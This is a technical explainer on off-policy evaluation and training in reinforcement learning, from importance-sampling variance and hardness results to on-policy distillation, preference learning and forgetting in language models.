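Marginalised importance sampling can avoid the long products by weighting each step by the ratio of how often the two policies visit that state and action. If the five decisions in a conversation don't affect one another and the log records the outcome of each, a tester can treat 10,000 conversations as 50,000 separate decisions. Every weight is then 8 or 0.222, and the effective sample size is about 7,760 decisions instead of 0.9 conversations.

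Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the variance of estimates using visit ratios grows no faster than $T^2$ if those ratios and the single-decision weights are bounded and the visit patterns settle down over time. The total reward can grow in proportion to $T$, so the relative error need not get worse. The result assumes that the tester knows the ratios exactly, but errors in estimating them add to the variance.

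Over short tasks, marginalised weights can do worse than ordinary ones. Suppose every conversation earns one point at its first step. At the second step, the old model is equally likely to choose an action that earns nothing or one that earns half a point, while the new model chooses the action that earns nothing 60% of the time. The new model's true value is 1.2 points. Weighting whole trajectories gives 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 when the second step earns nothing and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 when it earns half a point, so every estimate is exact. Marginalised weighting reweights only the second step's reward, giving 1.0 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Both methods are right on average, but here only the marginalised estimates vary.

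No weighting method is always best, because an estimate adds up weighted rewards from several steps, and errors at different steps can cancel or reinforce one another. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill give three two-step examples, each with a different ranking of the methods. In one, trajectory-wise weighting is best and marginalised weighting is worst. Voloshin and colleagues had already seen marginalised weights do worse than ordinary importance sampling in experiments.

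The $T^2$ bound helps little when the state is all the text so far, because the ratio of visits is then the same long product as before and has no useful upper limit.

### Why coverage and a correct model may not be enough

Fitted Q evaluation learns a value function instead of using weights, but this doesn't avoid the problem. In supervised learning, a moderate number of examples is enough if the tester has the right kind of function and varied enough data. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that under the same two conditions, a moderate number of examples may not be enough for off-policy evaluation.

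The setting describes each state and action by $d$ numbers, called features. The true value function of every policy is a weighted sum of these features, and the data covers all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Even so, for some tasks with $H$ decisions, any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

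The proof uses a task with $H$ levels. Each level has $d/2$ ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which doesn't. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, scaled so that its value must be $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs. One action in every ordinary state leads to the special state on the next level. Values therefore grow by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ at each level from the end of the task back to its start.

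The only informative rewards in the data come from the last level, where ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1, like a coin toss. In one version of the task, the coin is fair and every policy has a value of 0. In the other, the coin has a bias of $(d/2)^{-H/2}$ and every policy has a value of 1. With $d = 20$ features and $H = 10$ levels, the biased coin comes up +1 in 50.0005% of tosses, and telling it from a fair one takes on the order of ten billion tosses. Fitted Q evaluation would make a tiny error in its estimate for the last level and multiply it at every level above.

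This data covers every feature, but its coverage is arguably still poor, because the target policy starts in a special state and the log contains no such states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with better coverage, which meets a condition called concentrability. For any policy, the probability of being in a given state and taking a given action is never more than 16 times the probability of that pair in the data. The tester also knows that the true value function is one of two candidates. Even so, the number of samples any method needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and there can be arbitrarily many states.

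The difficulty comes from extra data. The action under test leads to one of a hidden set of intermediate states, but the log mixes these with similar states that no policy can reach. Reachable states lead either to a reward of 1 or to nothing. Unreachable ones lead either to a side exit, whose reward is not in the log, or to nothing. The tester has to tell two possible worlds apart:

| | World A | World B |
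|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to the reward | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to the side exit | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of records leading to the reward | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of records leading to the side exit | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of records leading to nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| True chance of reward from the action under test | 1/4 | 1/2 |

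The overall frequencies are the same in both worlds, but the action is worth twice as much in world B. The only remaining evidence comes from seeing the same intermediate state more than once, which rarely happens when there are many states and few records. A tester who could run the policy would find the answer after a modest number of tries.

This example needs only three steps, so the estimates can fail on short tasks too. It relies on data about states that no policy reaches, but Foster and colleagues also prove a version in which real policies generate the data. In that version, the required sample size grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage limit or the effective horizon. Both proofs concern logs of separate steps, and the paper leaves open whether logs of whole trajectories would make the problem easier.

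*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) examines how the amount of data needed depends on how evenly the data covers the features. With the best possible coverage, the paper's hard cases need a sample size exponential in the number of features. The requirement rises as coverage gets slightly worse, and at a certain point even infinite data isn't enough because the necessary information is missing from it.

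Estimates can fail even with infinite data, as an example with two states shows. Suppose the log covers only state A, which gives no reward and always leads to state B, where the policy stays and collects a fixed reward. A's value is $\gamma$ times B's, so a single feature, equal to $\gamma$ in A and 1 in B, can represent both values correctly. Every recorded step fits this relationship whatever the reward in B is, so the log contains no information about the size of that reward, even though it covers the only feature.

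### When a moderate amount of data is enough

These results describe the worst tasks that satisfy the stated conditions, and stronger conditions rule such tasks out. Wang and colleagues give one such condition, based on how far the policies differ. At each step, they compare the features that the target policy would lead to next with those in the data, and express the mismatch as a factor of at least 1. The bound on the squared error contains the product of these factors. If the data matches the target policy's states, every factor can be 1. If the factor is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the product is about 117.

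Another sufficient condition, called Bellman completeness, concerns the functions that the tester fits. Each round of fitted Q evaluation calculates new targets from the previous estimate, and the chosen family of functions must be able to represent the targets from every round as well as the final answer. If it can, and the data covers all features, the required sample grows only polynomially with the horizon. Bellman completeness is hard to guarantee in practice because adding a single function to the family can break it, as Foster and colleagues point out. A larger network can represent more functions, but it also has more possible targets to represent.

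Until recently, each of these settings had its own definition of coverage. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) connects these definitions for methods that write the value function as a weighted sum of features. It analyses LSTDQ, a standard method that finds the weights by solving one set of linear equations.

Their measure of coverage starts with the average features $\phi_0$ of the target policy's first state and action. From the log, one can fit a matrix $B$ that best predicts the next step's features from the current ones when the target policy chooses the next action. Applying $B$ repeatedly gives a forecast of the features that the policy will meet, and the measure compares this forecast with the data:

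$$C=\mu_\phi^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu_\phi,\qquad \mu_\phi=(1-\gamma)\left(\phi_0+\gamma B\phi_0+\gamma^2B^2\phi_0+\cdots\right)$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the data varies in each feature direction, and $C$ is large when the forecast points in directions where the data varies little. For a large log of $n$ steps, the error in the policy's estimated value is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$.

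When every state-action pair has its own feature, $C$ becomes the mean squared ratio of visits, which is the same 6.44 as before for the shop with one decision. If the family of functions satisfies Bellman completeness, $B$ predicts the average next features exactly and $C$ equals the measure earlier work used in that setting. The account also fits Wang and colleagues' hard example, where $B$ multiplies the forecast by $\sqrt{d/2}$ at each level even though the real features never grow.

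A version of $C$ can be calculated from the log alone, which makes it more useful than most theoretical conditions. But the guarantee also assumes that the features can represent the target policy's true value function, which may be impossible to check from the log.

### How the estimators compare in tests

Theory doesn't establish how often real tasks resemble the hard cases, so researchers also compare estimators on simulated tasks, where they can run the target policy to find its true value. DOPE, a benchmark from 2021, extended tests like those of Voloshin and colleagues to larger control tasks. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that DOPE uses two collections of datasets and takes its target policies from different stages of training. The benchmark scores estimators on how close they come to the true values and whether they would pick a good policy. One of its measures,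 regret@k, is the difference in true value between the best policy overall and the best of the $k$ policies that an estimator ranks highest.

DOPE's results are a poor guide to how well weighting performs when the log includes the behaviour policy's probabilities. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that DOPE estimated these probabilities from the data. The 2023 paper's experiments used the true probabilities, which made both per-decision importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator more accurate. They also added different amounts of random noise to the target policies' actions, to test a wider range of differences from the behaviour policy.

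Newer estimators go through similar tests. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) introduces an estimator that builds simulated trajectories with a diffusion model. The paper compares it with six other methods on ten target policies per task, using five random seeds for each pair of dataset and policy. As in the earlier benchmarks, the true values come from running every policy. Testers who need off-policy evaluation usually can't run the policies, so they can't tell which estimator works on their task.

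### Choosing an estimator without on-policy data

Most estimators that avoid long products of weights have settings of their own, such as the size of the network and how long to train it. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who uses off-policy evaluation to choose the settings for training a policy then needs another way to choose the settings for the evaluation itself.

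In supervised learning, a developer can compare models by how well they predict held-back data. Held-back off-policy data doesn't contain correct answers for the target policy's value. A developer can instead check each candidate value function for consistency, by squaring the difference between its value at one step and the reward plus its value at the next, but this can favour a wrong function over the correct one.

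Scoring predictions by the squared difference between each one and the next can favor wrong predictions. Suppose a conversation is equally likely to satisfy or annoy a customer, and then every annoyed customer leaves while every satisfied one stays. The true chance of losing the customer is 0.5 at the start, 0 once satisfied and 1 once annoyed. These correct values give a squared difference of 0.25 at the first step and 0 at the second, when the customer stays or leaves as predicted. Wrong values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75 for the same three states give 0.0625 at each step, or 0.125 in total. The wrong values get half the penalty because the calculation counts the customers' real unpredictability as an error.

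LSTD-Tournament, the method that Liu, Zhao and colleagues propose, averages the differences before removing their sign, so that unpredictable variation cancels out. To catch errors that are positive in some states and negative in others, it first multiplies each difference by the value that some candidate assigns to that state and action. Each candidate $Q_i$ gets the score

$$\max_j\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum Q_j(s,a)\left(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_i(s',a')\right)\right|$$

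and the method picks the candidate with the lowest score. In the customer example, the correct function scores zero apart from sampling noise. The wrong one doesn't, because its value for annoyed customers is consistently too low.

To test such methods, the researchers needed candidate value functions of known quality. They made 15 versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with different strengths of gravity, and another 15 with different amounts of random noise. One version served as the real world and produced a log of 3,200 steps. The researchers calculated a candidate from each version by running the target policy in it many times.

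LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Others sometimes beat it but failed badly when a different version served as the real world. To the researchers' surprise, the more complicated methods, which had access to the simulators, did worse overall. Choosing between candidates was hardest when they differed moderately, because very similar candidates give nearly the same answer and very different ones are easy to tell apart. Most methods also got worse as the share of on-policy data in the log fell, so poor coverage makes selecting an estimator harder, much as it does estimation.

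The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament assumes that one candidate is exactly right, and it weakens when candidates are very similar, as they often are when they come from slightly different settings. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) addresses both problems. Its method uses the differences between candidates, $Q_i-Q_j$, as multipliers and subtracts a penalty that depends on the size of those differences. The ideal multiplier would be the candidate's actual error, which is close to the difference between that candidate and another one if the other is nearly right. The new guarantee covers cases where every candidate is somewhat wrong, although the basic version needs a further condition on how errors carry over from one step to the next. Reweighting the data to match the target policy's visits removes that condition but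 requires estimates of the visit ratios.

The version of LSTD-Tournament that Liu, Zhao and colleagues used in their main experiments rescales the multipliers by how much they vary in the held-back data. The paper also finds that this version can choose badly when the candidates differ mainly in rare states that happen to be missing from that data.

In tests on Hopper, the basic version of the new method often chose more accurately than LSTD-Tournament. On the full DOPE tasks, van der Laan and colleagues found that LSTD-Tournament did slightly better, but the differences between the selection methods were small compared with the error that remained with all of them. Better estimates of the visit ratios didn't consistently improve estimates of a policy's value.

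## Why is it harder to learn from another policy's data?

Training on old data runs into the same gaps in coverage as using it to score a fixed policy, but training also changes the policy. Each update moves the policy towards whatever looks good in the data, including actions that look good only because nobody has tried them.

A system that learns the values of actions from another policy's data overrates some actions that are missing from the data, which therefore can't correct the error. If a system instead imitates a teacher, a small mistake can take it into a situation the teacher never faced, where it has no example to follow. Whatever a system learns, its mistakes change as it trains, while a fixed dataset contains only the situations and answers of the policy that produced it.

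### Overrated actions

Q-learning, the method behind many game-playing systems, learns the values of actions much as fitted Q evaluation does. The difference is that the target for each recorded step uses the best-looking next action instead of the target policy's average:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum is taken over every possible action, including those missing from the data. The network has to estimate the values of the missing actions from similar cases, and the maximum favours estimates that are too high. Suppose a state has one recorded action, worth 0.6, and ten untried ones, each worth 0.5. The estimates for the untried actions are right on average, but each is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. The chance that at least one estimate is 0.7 is 1,023 in 1,024. The learner will therefore almost certainly pick an untried action with an estimated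 value of 0.7, even though it is worth only 0.5 and the recorded action is worth 0.6.

Researchers call this extrapolation error. The formula also carries the false 0.7 back to earlier states, where it makes the actions that lead to this state look better than they are. A learner that gathers its own data would soon try the action and correct the estimate, but with a fixed dataset the error stays. Training for longer doesn't help, because the dataset has no record of what happens when the action is taken.

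Most offline learning methods therefore keep the new policy close to the recorded actions, or deliberately lower the value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. As a result, the new policy may miss a better action because the old policy seldom took it.

### The tandem experiment

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked while the other rode along and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that moved themselves developed normal visual skills. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney built a version of this experiment for game-playing networks, following an observation other researchers had made in 2019.

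Researchers trained two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The active network played the game and stored its experience. Both networks trained on identical batches of that experience, in the same order, but the passive network played only during tests. If only the content of the data mattered, the two should have ended up playing about equally well.

The main experiment covered 57 Atari video games, with up to 200 million steps of play in each. The passive network generally failed to learn properly from the same data that the active network learned from successfully. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. Their estimates tended to agree for the actions that the active network usually took and to differ for the rest. In about 12 of the games, the passive network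 strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

One possible cause was the way the formula passes errors back from state to state. To test this, the researchers gave the passive network the active network's targets, so both trained on the same examples and learned to predict the same numbers. The overestimates disappeared, but most of the gap in performance remained. Passing errors back seems to make the problem worse, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

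In a variant called the forked tandem, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network normally, copied it and froze the original. The frozen original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy began as a good player, with data from a policy identical to its own starting policy, yet in all but the easiest games its play quickly got much worse. The same happened when the researchers replaced Q-learning with ordinary supervised prediction of the total reward that followed each recorded action. The copy's predictions for the recorded actions were accurate, but the frozen policy nearly always took the action it rated highest, so the data contained little information about the others. The copy also chooses the action it rates highest, so overrating a single alternative can change what it does.

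Data can therefore be on-policy when training starts and stop being useful soon afterwards. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the data combined with a network that generalises too freely across them. Several other results fit this explanation. The passive network did relatively better when the active one took more random actions, which filled some of the gaps. It did worse with extra training on the same data. When it shared all but the last layer with the active network and trained only that layer, it had little room to generalise differently, and it played as well as the active one.

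The gap shrank substantially when just 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

These experiments used learning algorithms without the cautious adjustments that offline methods add, and the usual store held only the latest million steps. Other researchers had trained good players offline from full records of 200 million steps. When Ostrovski and colleagues enlarged the store, the passive network still declined in most cases, but later. They conjecture that this kind of training is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something strongly restrains the network. This conjecture is about networks that learn values and may not hold for methods that learn something else.

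One of their side experiments suggests such a method. When the passive network was trained to match the active one's estimates for every action, instead of learning only from the action taken, the gap between them shrank greatly and in some games closed. Estimates for untried actions can supply much of the information missing from a record of what was done.

### How an imitator drifts away from its teacher

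The simplest way to learn from a teacher is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on the teacher's recorded states and actions. It doesn't estimate values, so it avoids the kind of extrapolation error described above. But it learns only from states that the teacher reached.

Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in each state on the teacher's path, and the task has $T$ decisions. After its first mistake, the learner may reach states the teacher never visited, and in the worst case it gets every remaining decision wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ can therefore lead to up to $T-t+1$ wrong decisions, including the mistake itself. Summed over all steps, the expected number of wrong decisions is at most $\varepsilon T^2$. This growth is called compounding error.

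If the teacher is available during training, the learner can run its own policy and have the teacher mark what it would have done in each state the learner reached. The learner adds these answers to its training data and repeats. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published this algorithm, called DAgger, in 2011. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states it visits, the expected number of wrong decisions is $\varepsilon T$.

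With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the difference looks like this:

| Decisions in the task | Offline bound, $\varepsilon T^2$ | Expected errors if every decision after the first mistake is wrong | With interaction, $\varepsilon T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 901 | 10 |

Over 100 decisions, the offline bound allows every decision to be wrong, so it guarantees nothing. The actual worst case is 37 errors, because the learner has a 63% chance of leaving the teacher's path at some point. With interaction, we would expect one error.

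The figures count wrong decisions, not the harm they cause. If the shop's model wrongly deletes a customer's account and nobody can restore it, knowing what the teacher would do next helps little. Interaction is useful when the learner can recover from its mistakes and the teacher can show it how.

### When recorded demonstrations are enough

The table assumes a fixed error rate of 1%. If the learner can copy the teacher exactly, its error rate will fall below 1% as demonstrations accumulate, which changes the comparison.

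Suppose a learner has a million candidate policies, including the teacher's, and the teacher always does the same thing in the same state. The learner discards every candidate that disagrees with any recorded trajectory. A candidate that would leave the teacher's path in 2% of trajectories has a chance of $0.98^{1000}$, or about 1.7 in a billion, of matching all 1,000 recorded trajectories. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any policy this bad remains is at most about 1 in 600. So the learner almost certainly stays on the teacher's path in at least 98% of trajectories, however long they are. Even if every decision in the other 2% were wrong, the expected number of wrong decisions would grow in proportion to the trajectory length $T$ instead of $T^2$.

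Foster and colleagues generalised this in 2024. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that the apparent gap between behaviour cloning and interactive imitation disappears when the learner can represent the teacher's policy accurately. The older bounds still hold, but they start from an error rate per decision, and for such a learner that rate falls quickly enough to cancel the extra factor of $T$.

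Often the learner can't represent the teacher's policy, for example when a small language model imitates a large one. Viano and colleagues studied this case and found a different benefit of interaction. Much of what a teacher does may be arbitrary. If a support agent opens with "Hello" to some customers and "Hi" to others, by a complicated habit that makes no difference to anyone, a small learner shouldn't waste capacity on reproducing it. A standard identity shows what does matter:

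$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\left[\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a\mid s_t)-\pi(a\mid s_t)\big)\,Q^{E}(s_t,a)\right]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the learner, and $Q^E(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the teacher continue. If "Hello" and "Hi" have the same value, differences in how often the two policies use them cancel out. The learner therefore needs a network that can represent $Q^E$, which may be much simpler than the teacher's behaviour.

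The expectation can't be evaluated from recorded demonstrations alone because it averages over states that the learner visits, and the demonstrations don't include the teacher's actions in those states. The paper's algorithm, OVI, gets these actions by interaction and sets the policy one step at a time. It settles the first decision, runs the policy to see which states come second, asks the teacher what to do there, and so on. The learner never sees any rewards. The number of questions to the teacher depends on the complexity of the value functions, not that of the teacher's policy.

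Interaction is also provably necessary here. If we know only that the learner can represent the teacher's values, any offline method needs an amount of data that must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the teacher's policy. A learner that matches the teacher's total reward without matching its path will leave the recorded states, and the data doesn't show what happens after that.

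In tests on simulated control tasks, the teacher was a network 64 units wide. Each learner had either ten demonstrations or ten rounds of questions, and the researchers repeated everything with 50 random seeds. OVI earned more reward than behaviour cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's. The guarantee is loose, since the number of questions can grow with at least the fifth power of the task's length. Still, the results suggest that plenty of demonstrations can be enough for a capable learner, while one that can't copy its teacher has more to gain from asking about the situations it gets into itself.

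### Preference data that falls behind the model

The effect of a changing learner is easy to see in language models, because developers can train the same model on fixed and on fresh data. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. It raises the model's probability of the better answer relative to the other. Developers usually collect the pairs before training starts.

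As the model improves, it stops writing answers like those in the old pairs. By then it needs comparisons between fairly good answers, but those pairs mostly compare worse ones. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse what happens if the model instead writes a new batch of pairs after each round of training. Each round brings the model closer to the ideal policy, so its next batch covers that policy's answers better, which makes the next round more accurate.

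The analysis assumes that answers have hidden quality scores which determine the chance of each label, and that the policy has a simple mathematical form. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model can cover the ideal policy, $R$ the size of the region in which the ideal policy may lie, and $\varepsilon$ the error we will accept. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the numbers of labelled pairs are

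$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With $C=10{,}000$, $R=9.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, offline learning needs about a million pairs and on-policy learning about 45,000. The paper calls the separation exponential, which is true of the factor that multiplies $C$, since it falls from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to a logarithm. But the total saving is limited because the first term dominates for very small errors. In this example, on-policy learning never reduces the number of pairs needed by more than a factor of about 120. It also needs roughly $C$ pairs to get started, and if the first model almost never writes a good answer, finding one by sampling from it is slow.

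Kim and colleagues compared offline and on-policy training of a small model that summarised online posts. The offline version made five passes over pairs of summaries from the starting model, while the on-policy version wrote new pairs for each of its five rounds. A separate reward model labelled the pairs. Over five repeated runs, the on-policy version improved steadily, while the offline version levelled off and even got worse after its first pass. Since both began with the same data, the difference came from keeping the data up to date.

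A second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and general chat prompts. The score is the share of comparisons that the model won against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for the length of its answers:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, after three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

Offline training on fixed data produced about two thirds of the total improvement. The offline model also scored slightly higher on tests of science questions and truthfulness. The benefit of fresh data was the further improvement after the first round.

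Well-chosen fixed data can also speed up on-policy training. In another theoretical result from the same paper, half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a sampling plan that the developer designs in advance to reveal every relevant difference between answers. Under the paper's assumptions, training then needs only two rounds, and the amount of data required no longer depends on how poorly the starting model covers the ideal policy.

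### A teacher that grades the student's own text

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to behave like a larger one, the teacher. In the off-policy form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them token by token. The student therefore only learns to continue text that the teacher wrote. If it makes an early mistake when writing its own answer, it has to continue from text unlike its training data.

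On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), a post from a company that offers a model-training service, describes a simple version with this reward for the token $x_t$:

$$r_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

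If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is −2.3 if the teacher gave it 0.05 and +0.6 if the teacher gave it 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give one reward for the whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

In the post's example, a student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignores melting. The teacher penalises the phrases that start the wrong line of reasoning. It gives the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer follows naturally from everything before it.

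For a test on mathematics, Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained it on teacher-written solutions to 400,000 prompts. It then scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. By extrapolating the trend, the company estimated that off-policy distillation would need about 2 million prompts for the same score, which would take 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one counts the cost of producing the teacher's solutions. The saving is therefore relative to a run that nobody carried out. The original developers of the Qwen3 models had reported measured costs for a similar comparison:

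| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Both comparisons begin with off-policy distillation, so they show the value of adding on-policy data afterwards, not of using on-policy data alone. This order may be necessary. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation sometimes fails completely, even when the teacher is better than the student. One 1.5-billion-parameter student learned nothing from a 7-billion-parameter teacher of the same family. When its teacher was instead a slightly weaker model, which other researchers had made by further training a copy of the student, it closed more than 80% of the gap to the teacher's score.

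The researchers argue that the teacher must reason similarly to the student and also know something the student doesn't. When their styles differ too much, it helps to train the student on the teacher's text first. A student trained on 200,000 teacher-written answers before on-policy distillation ended up clearly better than one that skipped this step.

Another limit is that text that is on-policy for the student is off-policy for the teacher. The longer the student writes, the less the text resembles what the teacher would write. Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 0.02. Training worked best with answers of up to about 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and runs with limits of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens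 became unstable late in training. An agent's record of a long task can easily exceed these lengths, so a teacher's grades may be least reliable for the tasks in which compounding error is worst.

### Why fresh data reduces forgetting

Training a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this depends on where the training data comes from. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks (following instructions, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle) and measured how far accuracy fell on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety tests.

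One group of models learned from correct answers by a 70-billion-parameter model. Another used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. For the larger models, the changes in percentage points were:

| Model and training task | Teacher's answers: gain | Loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | Loss on other tasks |
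|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. The teacher's answers produced the larger gain on instructions, but they also produced the larger loss elsewhere in every row. For Llama, that loss was always greater than the gain.

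GRPO differs from supervised training in more than the source of its data, so the researchers changed one feature at a time. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made little difference, except for Llama on instruction following. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, reduced the gains but kept the losses low in most cases. With rewards of 0 and 1, the basic form of REINFORCE amounts to supervised training on the correct answers the model currently writes. The freshness of the data is therefore probably why the losses stayed low.

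Models trained on correct answers written by their own starting version still forgot a lot. When the researchers had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it became as accurate as a model trained on the teacher's answers, with little or no forgetting. This takes much less compute than generating new data for every update, and the result suggests that data can be a little out of date without doing much harm.

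Thinking Machines saw something similar when it trained Qwen3-32B on samples of the model's own unaltered output. The model's instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate, although one would expect no change from training a model on what it already writes. The company's tentative explanation is that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so the first update moves the model a little and the remaining samples become off-policy.

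Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a simulation in which the model's answers form a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training stretches the curve to cover every target answer and takes some probability away from the old hump. On-policy training adjusts only answers that the model already gives, so it can shift the new hump and leave the old one almost unchanged. When the curve has a single hump, on-policy training causes slightly more forgetting than supervised training. On-policy training's protection against forgetting seems to depend on the model already having some ability at the new task.

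On-policy training is also poorly suited to teaching new facts, because a model can't by chance generate the contents of a document it has never seen. Thinking Machines combined off-policy and on-policy data. Training on company documents mixed with general chat raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

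### Making use of old data

Generating fresh data takes a lot of compute, so most developers train on some data from older policies. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard to avoid for agents in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*. Each trajectory takes many rounds of generating text and calling tools, so discarding it after one update would be wasteful. Memory limits also force developers to split a batch into parts and train on them in turn. By the last part, the policy being trained is no longer the one that produced the data.

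The usual correction is to give each token an importance weight. Standard algorithms also clip the weight, so that a token stops contributing to the update once its weight has moved too far from 1 in the direction the update favours. This often works, but the paper describes a run in which it didn't. A 7-billion-parameter model was learning to answer questions with a search tool. Between steps 250 and 300, its estimates of which actions were good became erratic, the share of valid tool calls collapsed and the size of the updates exploded. Shortly before this, the weights had begun to vary widely on tokens that only mark the format of a tool call, and the model then stopped following that format.

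To address this, the researchers give all tokens in a turn the same weight, the geometric mean of their individual weights. If each of 100 tokens has a weight of 1.05, the product is 131 but the geometric mean is still 1.05. They also scale down updates when clipping becomes frequent. In their tests, this prevented the collapses. The new weight no longer corrects exactly for the difference between the policies, so the method trades some accuracy for stability.

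Old data can also be used as a starting point instead of something to copy. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with PrefixRL, a method for problems so hard that a model almost never solves them. Reinforcement learning stalls on such problems because every attempt earns a reward of zero, which gives the model nothing to learn from. An earlier run may have produced a correct solution, but that solution is a poor example to imitate because the current policy would hardly ever write it.

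PrefixRL gives the model the first part of an old solution, lets it write the rest, and trains it only on the part it wrote. To see why this helps, suppose a solution requires ten choices and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. It would succeed about once in a million attempts. With the first eight choices already made, it would succeed about once in 16. Once it has learned to finish from there, it can practise from earlier points.

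Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 mathematics problems that their version of Llama-3.1-8B had not solved in 512 attempts each. They kept sampling from the model until they had one correct solution per problem, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. PrefixRL trained on these 3,000 partly solved problems together with the 1,000 originals. The strongest alternative was to imitate the old solutions first and then apply reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the solutions. With equal computation, its accuracy on the original problems was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for a Qwen model.

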